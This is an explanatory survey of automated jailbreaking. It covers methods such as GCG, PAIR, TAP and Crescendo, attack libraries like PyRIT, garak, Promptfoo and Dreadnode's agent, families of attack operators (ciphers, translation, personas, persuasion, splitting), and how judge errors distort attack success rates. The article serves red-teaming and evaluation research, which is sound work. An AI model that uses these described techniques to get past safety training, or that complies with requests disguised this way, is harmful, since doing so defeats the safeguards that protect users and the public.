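# Automated jailbreaking by AI agents: attack libraries, the agents that use them, and the evidence on what works

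## What a jailbreak is and how attacks on language models came to be automated

Companies train their chat models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with a crime. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model comply with such a request anyway. People have traded jailbreaks since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Developers, academics and security firms also search for them with permission to find a model's weaknesses, a practice called red teaming. Language models now do much of this searching. In the newest systems, one model picks attacks from a large collection, tries them on another model, reads the responses and tries something else. Such a system may succeed because it chooses attacks well or because it tries many times, and researchers can't tell which from the success rate alone.

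### Refusals, jailbreaks and prompt injection

Developers first train a chat model on an enormous body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). This stage gives the model most of its abilities, including some that developers would rather not make available to the public. Further training teaches it to follow instructions. Then, in safety training, human raters or other AI models compare answers, and the developer adjusts the model toward the preferred ones, which for some kinds of request are refusals. The model then tends to refuse those requests, but it keeps the underlying ability to fulfill them.

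*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) defines a jailbreak attack in terms of a prompt P that asks for something the model should refuse. The attacker submits a modified prompt P′, and the attack succeeds if the model gives an on-topic answer to P. The attack fails if the model refuses P′, and a muddled or off-topic reply counts as unclear. The answer does not have to be accurate, so confident but wrong instructions would still count as a successful jailbreak.

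The definition depends on what the developer trained the model to refuse, and people can disagree about that. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company shut both off for all customers (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Anthropic understood the reason to be a jailbreak of Fable 5. In a statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison, the company described "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" that amounted to asking the model to fix the flaws in a particular codebase. (A universal jailbreak would work for nearly any forbidden request.) Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who read the government's report, saw no bypass. Fable 5 had refused to review flawed code for security problems and had then agreed to repair it, which is what people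 defending software need from such a model.

People also confuse jailbreaks with prompt injection, as Willison (2024) complained. A prompt injection makes a model follow instructions from a source it should not obey. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it, and the model complies. This can happen because instructions and data reach the model as one stream of tokens, with no built-in boundary between them.

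Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, define a jailbreak by its goal and an injection by its mechanism, so an attack can be one without being the other. Making a translation tool write code is an injection but not a jailbreak, since safety training does not forbid code. If someone coaxes forbidden content out of a model that has no application around it, that is a jailbreak but not an injection, because there is no instruction to override. An attack can also combine the two. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) treats injection as the way into a system and jailbreaking as a later step that the injected text may include.

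### Why safety training leaves gaps

Wei and colleagues proposed two reasons why safety training fails, and they built attacks from each to see whether the reasons held up.

Wei and colleagues called one reason jailbreaks work "competing objectives". Developers train the same model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to be safe, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes these aims conflict. For example, the prompt can tell the model to begin its answer with a cheerful, harmless phrase. The model complies because it has learned to follow harmless instructions. In ordinary text a refusal would be very unlikely after such an opening, so the model tends to go on to answer the harmful request. To check that the opening mattered, they replaced it with a plain greeting, and the share of 32 harmful requests that GPT-4 answered fell from 22% to 6%. They also tested a prompt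 with rules against the usual wording of a refusal. GPT-4 answered 25% of the requests under those rules and none when the rules were reversed.

The other reason, mismatched generalization, is that safety training covers fewer kinds of input than the model understands. Pretraining text includes codes, rare languages and odd formats, while the examples that teach refusal come from a narrower range. The model can therefore understand some disguised requests that it hasn't been trained to refuse. When Wei and colleagues put the requests into a common text encoding, GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand them, giving unclear replies to 91% and answering 3%. The more capable GPT-4 understood every one and answered 34%, so its greater ability made it more vulnerable to this attack. Disguise still works on some recent systems. *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini*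 (Townsend, 2026) reports a technique that uses encryption to hide malicious instructions until they reach an environment the system trusts.

Wei and colleagues argued that scale alone would not close either gap, because the conflict between aims lies in what training optimizes and every new ability adds kinds of input that safety training has to cover. Their evidence about the mechanism is indirect, since they could test the companies' models only from outside. The success rates look more reliable. The strongest attacks did about as well on 317 requests that had not been used to design them.

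The same paper found that simple attacks worked on only some of the requests, but a combination of several worked on 94% of them with GPT-4. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) explores the same idea, that a model may resist techniques used separately but fail when they are combined. The most effective attack also varied from model to model. One popular hand-written prompt succeeded on 75% of requests to GPT-4 and on none to Anthropic's Claude v1.3, yet for each of the 32 requests, at least one of 28 attacks worked on each model. Wei and colleagues called this an "adaptive" attack, although it involved no adaptation. They ran all 28 attacks and counted a request as broken if any of them worked. An attacker could match the resulting 100% by trying every attack, or in one try per request by always choosing an attack that works.

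### One round of an automated attack

Most automated attacks that use a language model involve three roles. An attacker model writes or revises the attacks, a target model receives them, and a judge, which may be another model or a simpler program, decides whether an attack succeeded. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) states the task as a search for a prompt P such that JUDGE(P, R) = 1, where R is the target's response to P.

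Suppose, as a harmless example, that the target holds a secret word, "marigold", and an instruction never to reveal it. (Strictly speaking, extracting the word would be a prompt injection, since the rule comes from an instruction and not from safety training, but the loop is the same.) The attacker model receives the goal and proposes a message, perhaps a plain request for the word. The program sends it, and the target replies that it would rather not discuss flowers. The judge searches the reply for "marigold", does not find it and returns a score of 0. The program passes the message, the reply and the score back to the attacker model. The reply revealed that the word is a flower, so the next message might ask for help with a planting list for a sunny border. The loop ends when the judge reports a success or the attempts run out.

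Judging the response is easy here. It is harder for a harmful request, because the judge must determine whether a page of prose actually supplies the forbidden help, and judges produce both false positives and false negatives.

Researchers usually report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of goals or of attempts that the judge counts as successful. These two rates can differ widely. An attacker that makes 20 attempts at each of ten goals, and succeeds once per goal, has an ASR of 100% by goal and 5% by attempt. The query budget, which is the number of times the attacker may call the target for one goal, also matters because a larger budget gives the attacker more chances to succeed. Chao and colleagues ran 30 conversations in parallel, each with at most three rounds, for a budget of 90.

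Attacks also differ in what the attacker can see. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models*, separate white-box attacks, which use a model's internals, from black-box attacks, which use only its inputs and outputs. The internals include the model's parameters and its gradients, which show how a small change would shift the output. Anyone can mount a white-box attack on a model whose parameters are public. Outsiders who can reach a model only through a company's interface are limited to black-box attacks.

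### From hand-written prompts to agents

People wrote the earliest jailbreaks by hand and shared them on social media and dedicated websites. Many were elaborate role-play scripts. They took ingenuity to write and were brittle.

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, used a program instead of a person to write the attack. Their method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), leaves the request as it is and appends a string of tokens. It searches for the string that minimizes −log p(y | x), where x is the request plus the string and y is an opening that agrees to help. This exploits the same weakness as the dictated openings that Wei and colleagues used. The program uses the model's gradients to choose possible token swaps, tests a batch of them, keeps the best one and repeats. With Vicuna, a small open model, the method produced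 harmful behavior for 99 of 100 goals. Strings found on open models also worked on closed ones, succeeding for up to 84% of goals on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but only 2.1% on Claude.

GCG has practical drawbacks. It needs white-box access to at least one model, and its strings tend to be gibberish, which a filter for improbable text can catch. Chao and colleagues estimate that it takes about 256,000 queries per goal.

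Their alternative, Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), came out in October 2023 and is nearly the simplest form of the loop described above. The attacker model sees the full history of its attempts and has to assess whether each new prompt improves on the last. The target sees each prompt without that history. On a set of 100 goals with Vicuna as the target, PAIR succeeded on 88% of goals, against 56% for GCG, and needed about ten queries per success. Its prompts read as normal language, and it needs only black-box access to the target. However, it succeeded on only 48% of goals with GPT-4, 4% with Llama-2 and none with Claude 2.1.

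Each PAIR conversation follows a single line of revision. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) extended this into a branching search called Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), in which the attacker model writes several variations of each prompt. An evaluator model discards the unpromising ones, such as those that no longer match the goal, before they reach the target. The target answers the rest, and only the highest-scoring prompts go on to the next round.

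Mehrotra and colleagues also ran an ablation, an experiment that removes or restricts one part of a system to measure its contribution. Against GPT-4 Turbo, the full TAP system succeeded on 84% of goals. Without branching, when the attacker model wrote only one variation per round, it succeeded on 48%. Without pruning, the success rate stayed within 12% of the full system's, but the number of queries nearly doubled. Newer methods still build on TAP, including *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026).

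PAIR and TAP both try to fit the attack into one message. In *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) describe Crescendo, a strategy that spreads the attack over a conversation. It opens with an innocuous question related to the subject, then builds on the target's replies, going a little further each turn so that no single message looks alarming. The researchers attribute its success to language models' tendency to follow patterns and to give weight to recent text, especially text the model wrote itself.

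In the automated version of Crescendo, a judge gives a score after every turn. *PsychoPass* (2026) describes an implementation in which the run ends when the score crosses a threshold or the turns run out. After a refusal, the program can step back and try another route a limited number of times without restarting the conversation. In tests by Russinovich and colleagues on a standard set of harmful requests, automated Crescendo outperformed four earlier techniques, including PAIR, by 29 to 61% on GPT-4.

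Testers now had a growing number of methods and had to choose for themselves which to use on which model. Some of these methods are attack operators, reusable functions that take a request and return a changed version of it, such as a translation. Others, including PAIR, TAP and Crescendo, are attack strategies, which propose, test and revise attacks over several attempts or turns. An attack library collects operators and strategies behind a common interface. From 2024, researchers began to automate the choice of method too, which led to the attack agent, a language model with tools and memory that selects, combines and revises attacks by itself. The software that gives the model its tools, memory and feedback is called a harness.

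*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) names two forerunners. Rainbow Teaming (2024) searched for many different kinds of failure instead of one best attack, and AutoRedTeamer (2025) combined two agents with a lasting memory of strategies. The paper's own agent, built at the security company Dreadnode, takes a goal in ordinary language and assembles an attack from a library of more than 45 strategies and 450 operators. Dheekonda and colleagues say the agent is new in how people work with it, not in its catalog of attacks. Their main demonstration, on Meta's Llama Scout model, used TAP, a strategy that was by then more than two years old.

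## What the open-source testing tools contain

Many of the attacks in Dreadnode's library come from published research and are also available in other tools. TAP and Crescendo, for example, are in PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source tool. Dheekonda and colleagues count PyRIT, garak and Promptfoo among the most widely adopted tools of this kind. These three and Dreadnode's software development kit (SDK), the code library its agent runs on, give a good idea of which attacks an agent can choose from, but it is much harder to learn from them which attacks work.

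### The tools and their owners

Microsoft's AI Red Team, set up in 2018, builds PyRIT (Python Risk Identification Tool) with outside contributors. Those contributors added the GCG and TAP attacks, according to *PyRIT* (Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues, 2024). The project's page on the Python Package Index (Microsoft, *PyRIT*) describes a command-line scanner for repeatable tests, a graphical interface for manual attacks, and a framework for programmers building their own tools.

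NVIDIA develops garak, a vulnerability scanner that Red Hat covers in a guide for developers (Aracan (2026), in *Red team your AI model with garak*). Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024), in *garak*, compare it to Nmap, which maps a network by sending packets to machines and analyzing the replies. The scanner sends prompts instead of packets and can test any dialog system, not just language models.

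Promptfoo runs from a configuration file in which the tester lists what to test for and how to attack. It is now part of OpenAI, according to Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026), a comparison of 16 tools. Promptfoo's code is still open source, and its guide *How to red team LLM Agents* describes the tool as free. OpenAI therefore owns a tool that its customers can use to test OpenAI's models.

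Dreadnode may soon change owners as well. The security company CrowdStrike agreed to buy it in November 2026. *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode, adding AI observability and testing* (Otto, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that put the price at $95 million. The deal had not closed when Agent Security Index checked on November 9. Dreadnode's SDK is open source, but using the agent requires access to the company's platform.

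Developers were still working on all three free tools in late 2026. Agent Security Index found code changes to each in November, and releases of garak and Promptfoo from October. It listed PyRIT 1.1.0, from September, and Microsoft has since released version 1.2.1. Promptfoo had about 27,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, garak 10,000 and PyRIT 4,800. Stars are public bookmarks, so they measure attention, not how well a tool finds weaknesses.

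### Different names for the same parts

The tools divide the work in similar ways but name the parts differently.

| Part | PyRIT | garak | Promptfoo | Dreadnode SDK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System under attack | target | generator | target | target |
| Source of goals or test prompts | dataset | probe | plugin | goal dataset |
| Attack operator | converter | buff | strategy | transform |
| Attack strategy | attack | probe | strategy | attack |
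| Judge | scorer | detector | grader | scorer |

The tools don't always divide or name their parts the same way. A garak probe combines the weakness to look for with the prompts that look for it. In promptfoo, "strategy" can mean either a simple rewording or a conversation of many turns. PyRIT's developers used to call attacks "orchestrators", and older guides still do. Garak's harness selects which probes to run and passes the replies to the detectors, so it has little in common with the harness that gives an agent its tools.

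In Microsoft's description of the simplest PyRIT run, an attack takes a prompt from a dataset, runs it through one or more converters, and sends the result to the target. A scorer then evaluates the reply. A separate memory stores the conversation so that later messages can build on it. The target can be something other than a model. To test a prompt injection hidden in a document, the first target might be the storage account where PyRIT puts the document, and the second might be the AI system that later reads it.

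Promptfoo can also give an attacker information that outsiders would not have. When the target is an agent with tools, Promptfoo can record what the agent does internally and pass a summary to the attack strategy. Suppose a content filter blocks one request, a permission check blocks another, and the user gets the same refusal both times. The summary shows which safeguard stopped which request, and the strategy can use that in its next attempt. The judge can use the same record to catch an agent that declines after already calling a forbidden tool.

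This feedback to the attacker is on by default when a tester turns on tracing for red teaming. Promptfoo advises turning it off for a first black-box test. A success rate measured with the feedback on cannot be compared with a black-box rate, even if the target, goals and query budget are the same.

### Families of attack operators

Dheekonda and colleagues sort their roughly 450 operators into 38 code modules. Microsoft sorts PyRIT's converters mainly by input and output type (text, audio, images, video or files). Most operators that reword a text request for a chat model belong to one of five families.

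Encoding operators rewrite the characters of a request. They include ciphers, Morse code, Braille and the standard encodings that computers use to transmit data. Some make smaller changes, such as replacing letters with lookalikes from another alphabet, which can get a request past a filter that searches for particular words.

Translation operators translate the request into another language or dialect, spell it in another script, or mix languages. Dheekonda and colleagues' rationale is that most models get their safety training mainly on ordinary English text. Both families exploit the gap in safety training that Wei and colleagues called mismatched generalization.

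Persona operators ask the target to play a role, or surround the request with a story about who is asking and why. Dreadnode's library lists them under "prompt injection", although they are jailbreaks when used to get around safety training. Persuasion operators leave the request readable and add a reason to comply, such as an appeal to authority, to emotion or to what other people do. Both families fit Wei and colleagues' other explanation, competing objectives.

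Splitting operators break a request into pieces that look harmless separately, all within one message. Crescendo does something similar over a whole conversation, but it is a strategy because it has to read each reply before writing the next message. Dreadnode groups splitting operators with methods for getting past guardrails, the filters that screen messages to or from a model.

These families account for at most 11 of Dreadnode's 38 modules. Many of the others attack the software around a model, for example by tampering with an agent's tools, planting false messages between agents or leaking data through a web link. Dheekonda and colleagues group 16 modules under "other" and don't say how many operators each module contains, so a reader can't tell how many of the 450 operators reword a request. Some operators also overlap. For example, the library lists both the Caesar cipher, which shifts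 every letter by a chosen number of places, and ROT13, which is the Caesar cipher with a shift of 13.

### Fixed and model-written operators

Some operators follow a fixed rule. ROT13, for example, always turns "marigold" into "znevtbyq". Others use a language model to rewrite the request, for instance by translating it or making it more persuasive. Microsoft divides PyRIT's text converters into the same two groups.

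A fixed operator, such as a cipher, runs almost instantly and needs no model, and another tester can reproduce its output exactly. A model-written change takes an extra model call, and the model may refuse to write the message. The wording also usually varies from run to run, so repeating the attack requires a saved copy of the text, which PyRIT and Dreadnode's platform both keep. However, the message reads more like something a person would write and can be tailored to the request. Dheekonda and colleagues argue that this makes it a better simulation of real attackers, but they give no measurements to support the claim.

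The target may not be able to read a request written in cipher. In Dreadnode's tutorial *Run your first AI red-teaming campaign*, the agent tests one harmful goal in five versions. The cipher version failed in all 70 attempts, and Dreadnode reports that the target treated the text as a puzzle to decode. The company tells users to regard refusals of encoded requests as inconclusive. This is sensible, since GPT-3.5 Turbo resisted encoded requests in Wei and colleagues' tests mostly because it could not understand them. A tester who counts such failures as refusals will overestimate how well the safety training works.

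### Chaining operators and placing them inside a strategy

Testers can chain text operators because each one takes text as input and returns text. If f translates a request x and g encodes text, then g(f(x)) is an encoded translation, which a third operator could change again.

The order in which converters are applied matters. Microsoft's *Using Prompt Converters* has an example with one converter that asks a model to rephrase the request and another that puts a dash between the letters. If the rephrasing comes first, the target gets a rephrased request with dashes in it. If the dashes come first, the rephrasing model has to work from a string of separated letters.

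Strategies also share a common form. In Dreadnode's SDK, each takes a goal, a target, an attacker model, a judge and an optional list of operators. According to Dreadnode's earlier SDK documentation, the operators sit between the strategy and the target. If a tester combines TAP with a cipher, the attacker model writes and revises its messages in plain language. The program encodes each message before sending it, so only the target receives the encoded version. The tester can add the cipher without changing TAP's code.

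This arrangement can also waste attempts. If the target can't decode the message, the attacker model receives a low score and rewrites the wording, although the wording was not the problem. That may be why the tutorial run made 70 attempts with the cipher and no more than two with any other version.

Microsoft's PyRIT lets testers swap nearly all of its components. They can substitute a converter that does nothing, which makes it easy to run the same attack with and without a disguise. Dreadnode's SDK can also attack older kinds of machine learning models, such as image classifiers. It uses the same cycle of proposing, testing, scoring and revising, but changes pixels instead of words.

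### From a goal to a report

A tester who uses a library directly has to know which attacks suit the target, write code to combine them and make sense of the output files. Dheekonda and colleagues built their agent to take over that work. (Dheekonda is also an author of the PyRIT paper, and Dreadnode's library includes some of PyRIT's converters.)

A person starts the process by typing a goal in ordinary language into a terminal program. In the secret-word example, the goal could be to test whether a certain model will reveal "marigold". Dreadnode tells users to be specific so that the judge can decide whether the target complied.

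The agent then assembles the context, including the attacks it has already run in the session and their results, and calls a language model to decide how to attack. In Dreadnode's tutorial that model is Claude Opus 4.8, and the log shows the agent first opening a guide to attack selection. Next, the agent uses a tool to combine a strategy with the target, an attacker model, a judge and any operators into a Python script based on the SDK.

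When the agent runs the script, the chosen strategy, such as TAP, writes and revises the attack messages, and the judge scores the target's replies between 0 and 1. The agent can revise the plan between runs, but it does not have to write any attack messages itself.

After the run, the agent reads the output and reports the best score, the attack success rate and the number of attempts. It also uploads the results to Dreadnode's platform, which keeps every prompt, reply and score. The platform rates the severity of each finding from its score and the kind of harm. It also matches findings to standard lists of security risks, such as the OWASP Top 10 for language models. A person can read the exchange behind a finding and overrule the judge model, and the platform then recalculates the totals. Dheekonda and colleagues included this step because the judge can make mistakes, such as counting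 a partial answer full of warnings as a complete success.

The platform also stores the script, so a tester can run it again. Dheekonda and colleagues describe every workflow as reproducible. The script is reproducible, but the attack may not be, because the attacker model may write different messages the second time.

The person can then ask for a different strategy or another operator without restating the goal. In most of the paper's examples of this, the person decides what to change and the agent carries it out.

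It is unclear how much the agent chooses for itself. In Dheekonda and colleagues' detailed example, the user asks for TAP by name. The user in Dreadnode's tutorial does the same, yet the company credits the agent with recognizing that TAP was a good fit. The agent in the tutorial chose only the operators, trying the goal unchanged and in four disguised versions that the user had not requested. Dheekonda and colleagues report that in their Llama Scout run the agent picked both the strategies and the operators.

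The agent can recommend an attack to users who don't know which one they want. The paper gives five rules of thumb for choosing, such as TAP or PAIR for an unfamiliar target, and Crescendo or another multi-turn strategy for a model that resists single messages. Dheekonda and colleagues say the recommendations draw on records of how each attack performs. But a person could follow the published rules without an agent, so the agent would have to do better than the rules to show that its judgment adds something.

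### Why something has to choose

Nobody can try everything in a library of this size. The number of ordered pairs of different operators is

450 × 449 = 202,050.

Each pair could go inside any of 45 strategies, which gives

202,050 × 45 = 9,092,250,

or about 9.1 million combinations for a single goal. Adding the cases with one operator or none makes little difference, but chains of three operators would bring the total above 4 billion. In the Llama Scout run, Dreadnode's system made 7,727 attempts in about three hours. At that pace, trying each of the 9.1 million combinations once would take almost five months per goal.

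The library has grown since the paper came out in May 2026. Dreadnode's documentation, *AI Red Teaming*, lists more than 100 strategies (up from 45), 600 operators (up from 450) and 140 scorers (up from 130). The same calculation now gives about 36 million combinations.

These totals include many combinations that make no sense. Four of the strategies in the May paper attack traditional models such as image classifiers, and some operators work only on pictures or sound. Translating an enciphered text is unlikely to produce anything useful. But even if only 100 operators and 20 strategies were suitable for a particular chat model, they would give 198,000 combinations per goal.

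So a tester has to choose among the attacks, but the size of the library doesn't show whether an agent is worth using, because a short fixed list might do nearly as well. At least one of Wei and colleagues' 28 attacks worked on each of their 32 requests. They tested models from 2023, though, and newer ones may be harder to break with a fixed list.

### What a catalog cannot show

Reading the code is enough to learn what an operator does to a request, but finding out whether it helps requires running the attack with and without it, on the same goals and with the same query budget. A long list of operators doesn't replace that test, particularly when some are near-duplicates.

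Independent reviews of the tools have not filled this gap. Agent Security Index compares features, licenses and release dates, and by its own account has no laboratory results yet. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) used hands-on testing to assess how well PyRIT supports attacks on AI agents, such as memory poisoning and tool misuse, but a tool's support for an attack doesn't show how often the attack succeeds.

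There is also little evidence about how well the agent chooses strategies. Dheekonda and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare its choices with those of human experts, which they say would take a controlled experiment. They say that the agent cuts the work from weeks to hours, but they did not time anyone doing the same job by hand. The three-hour run shows that the system is fast, but not whether an expert, or a script that picked attacks at random, would have found more in the same time.

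Dreadnode's tutorial shows how a successful run can mislead. The agent reported an attack success rate of 80% because four of the five versions of the goal worked. One of the four was the original, undisguised request, so no operator was needed. The high scores also went to code for a keylogger, a program that records what someone types, although the goal was to break the password on a login page.

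## How a successful attack is counted

Dreadnode's run against Llama Scout also produced a high success rate that is hard to interpret. The agent worked on 68 goals, some about harmful content and others about unfair or biased output, and carried out 674 attacks made up of 7,727 attempts. Dheekonda and colleagues report an attack success rate of 85%, but they classify only 401 of the 674 attacks (59.5%) as full jailbreaks.

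### What the 85% counted

In this run, an attack was one strategy applied to one goal, with or without an operator. The agent used three strategies (TAP, Crescendo and Graph of Attacks with Pruning, a relative of TAP) and four operators. Running each strategy on all 68 goals, once with each operator and once without any, would have taken 3 × 5 × 68 = 1,020 attacks, so the agent tried at most about two-thirds of the combinations.

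The results table sorts the attacks by outcome and by severity. Of the 674 attacks, 401 were jailbreaks, 20 got partial answers and 253 were refused. Of the 573 findings, 232 were critical, 141 high, 48 medium and 152 low. Dividing 573 by 674 gives 85.0%, so the headline figure appears to be the share of attacks that produced a finding of any severity.

The 152 low-severity findings were probably refusals. The jailbreaks and partial answers total 421, the same as the critical, high and medium findings combined, which would leave only refusals to be rated low. This is an inference, because the paper does not break severity down by outcome. The platform's low rating starts at a judge score of 0.3, which a reply might get for discussing the topic before declining. If the inference is right, more than a quarter of the counted successes were refusals. Excluding them would lower the success rate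 to 62.5%, and excluding the partial answers too would lower it to 59.5%.

The paper also gives a success rate for each strategy: 100% for Crescendo, 100% for Graph of Attacks and 96% for TAP. These rates can't average 85%, so Dreadnode must have calculated them differently from the 85% figure. They may be shares of goals achieved, since the same passage gives the average number of attempts per goal. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that most published "attack success rates" are shares of goals, not attacks.

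Dheekonda and colleagues do not say how many of the 68 goals the agent achieved. If it ran each combination no more than once per goal, the 401 jailbreaks could have come from anywhere between 27 and 68 goals.

Attacks succeeded 80% of the time without an operator, 100% with each of two persona operators, and 75% with a standard text encoding. Even without an operator, the strategy rewrote the request. The paper doesn't report results for sending each goal once, exactly as written, so it is unclear how many goals Llama Scout would have answered without any attack.

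Kimi K2 both wrote the attacks and judged the replies. If it misclassified certain answers as harmful or harmless, the same error could affect both the messages and the scores, with no other model to correct it. The strategies also keep the messages that score well, so they can favor messages whose replies the judge overrates. Dheekonda and colleagues give no error rate for this judge.

### Checking a judge against people

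Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri (2026), in *AUTORISE*, checked their judge before relying on it. In their system a coding agent rewrites an attack program and keeps the changes that raise its score, so a bad judge would misdirect the whole search. Three models from different companies vote on each answer, and an attack succeeds if at least two of them call the answer harmful. The researchers compared these votes with human labels on 1,100 pairs of prompts and answers from three public datasets. (The percentages for one dataset fit 300 pairs, not the 100 listed, so the total may have been 1,300.)

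Precision is the share of the answers the judge flagged as harmful that people also called harmful. Recall is the share of the answers people called harmful that the judge flagged. A judge with low precision counts failed attacks as successes, and one with low recall misses successful attacks.

Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

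where p_o is the share of answers on which they agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. If the judge and the human labelers each call half of the answers harmful, they will agree on about half of them by chance. Agreement on 90% then gives a kappa of (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance agreement gives 0.

The three models first used the scoring instructions, or rubric, from StrongREJECT, a published jailbreak benchmark. Average recall was 90.6%, but precision was only 66.5% and kappa 0.461. Gautam and colleagues concluded that this rubric did not separate engaging with a harmful topic from actually helping. They replaced it with one based on whether the answer gives usable instructions or otherwise makes harm easier. With the same models scoring the same answers, the new rubric raised precision to 91.3% and kappa to 0.790 but lowered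 recall to 86.0%.

### What a reported 60% can mean

Suppose a judge with the old rubric's average precision and recall flags 600 of 1,000 answers as harmful, for a reported success rate of 60%. Of those 600, 66.5%, or 399, are actually harmful. Those 399 are 90.6% of all the harmful answers, so the total is about 440 and the true success rate is about 44%.

This calculation assumes that the judge is as precise in the new test as in the old one. But precision depends on the share of answers that are harmful. If the target resists most attacks, the judge sees few harmful answers and many harmless ones that it could flag by mistake.

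The figures for WildGuardMix, one of the three datasets, show how large the effect can be. They imply that half of its 500 answers were harmful, and that the judge with the old rubric flagged 92% of the harmful answers and 51% of the others. Its precision was 64%. If the error rates stayed the same but only 100 of 1,000 answers were harmful, the judge would flag 92 of those and 461 of the other 900, and its precision would fall to 17%. The measured success rate would be 55%, when the true rate is 10%.

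It is safer to work from the two error rates directly. Chouldechova and colleagues show that, on average,

reported rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where α is the true success rate, TPR (the true-positive rate) is another name for recall, and FPR (the false-positive rate) is the share of harmless answers that the judge wrongly flags. Solving for α gives

α = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

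*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The table below applies it to a reported success rate of 60%. The false-positive rates follow from the accuracy, precision and recall that Gautam and colleagues published.

| Rubric | Dataset | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate | True rate behind a reported 60% |
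|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | JailbreakBench | 46% | 98% | 66% | impossible |
| Old | WildGuardMix | 64% | 92% | 51% | 21% |
| Old | JailJudge | 89% | 81% | 10% | 70% |
| New | JailbreakBench | 83% | 95% | 12% | 58% |
| New | WildGuardMix | 96% | 81% | 4% | 73% |
| New | JailJudge | 96% | 83% | 4% | 71% |

With the old rubric, a reported 60% could mean a true rate of 21% or 70%, depending on which dataset best resembles the new test. With the JailbreakBench error rates, a reported 60% would be impossible, because the judge would label about 66% of answers harmful even if none were. The new rubric narrows the range to 58–73%, and on two of the three datasets the reported rate would be too low.

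Lee and colleagues show that an imperfect judge tends to overstate low success rates and understate high ones. The point where it switches from one to the other depends on its error rates. Such a judge is therefore most likely to exaggerate an attack's success when the target is well defended.

A judge's errors can also distort comparisons between targets, because those errors may differ from one target to another. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge labels 80% of the answers from each correctly. For the first system, the judge catches 90% of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 30% of the rest, so the measured success rate is 60%. For the second, it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16%, so the measured rate is 46%.

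Chouldechova and colleagues cite earlier work in which judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe ways of responding for a harmful answer, but rarely made this mistake with other models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that correcting every model's attack success rate with one shared set of human labels can itself bias a comparison when the judge's error rates differ between models.

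### Judges on the output of attacks

Gautam and colleagues tested their judge on existing datasets, not on the answers their own attacks produced. Attacks can make a target write strange or garbled text, and a judge that does well on ordinary answers may do badly on such text.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tests judges on the output of five kinds of attack, including GCG and PAIR, against four open-weight models. People labeled 6,642 of the answers that a StrongREJECT judge had flagged as harmful, and found only 1,437 of them, about 22%, to be harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers.) The labelers were also fairly lenient, counting an answer as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even if the instructions would not have worked.

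The researchers then gave four other judges a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers. On average, these judges did only slightly better than a coin flip. They sometimes agreed almost unanimously on the wrong verdict. A majority vote like the one Gautam and colleagues used may therefore not remove errors that the judges share.

These errors can change which attack looks best. Best-of-N sends many randomly altered copies of a request and keeps the answer that a judge rates as most harmful, which gives the judge many chances to make a mistake in the attack's favor. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of the attacks tested, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision.

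The near-chance result probably exaggerates how bad judges are overall. People labeled only answers that one judge had already flagged as successful attacks, which left out the plain refusals that any judge should recognize. The four judges were also specialized classifiers, some built on older models, not the newer general-purpose models that Gautam and colleagues used. Still, flagged answers are the ones counted in a reported success rate, so errors among them matter most.

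A strict judge can instead miss real successes. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, tested commercial models for the research organization FAR.AI. Their judge counts an attack as successful only if the answer passes on three scores: how fully it complies, how relevant it is to the goal, and how many items it contains from a checklist of harmful details. On 600 attempts that people had labeled, the judge counted 2.3% of the failures as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes. With those error rates, a reported success rate of 60% would mean a true rate of about 78%.

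The missed successes also affect the leaderboard's main result, the number of universal jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues call an attack universal if it succeeds on at least 75% of the 72 goals in one domain, such as chemistry or biology. If the judge misses 23.6% of successes, an attack that works on every goal will score about 76% and barely qualify. In biology the judge missed 33%, so a perfect attack would average 67% and not qualify. The judge probably does better on clear-cut successes, since ten attacks on Grok 4.3 did qualify in biology. Even so, the true number of universal jailbreaks is probably higher than the leaderboard shows.

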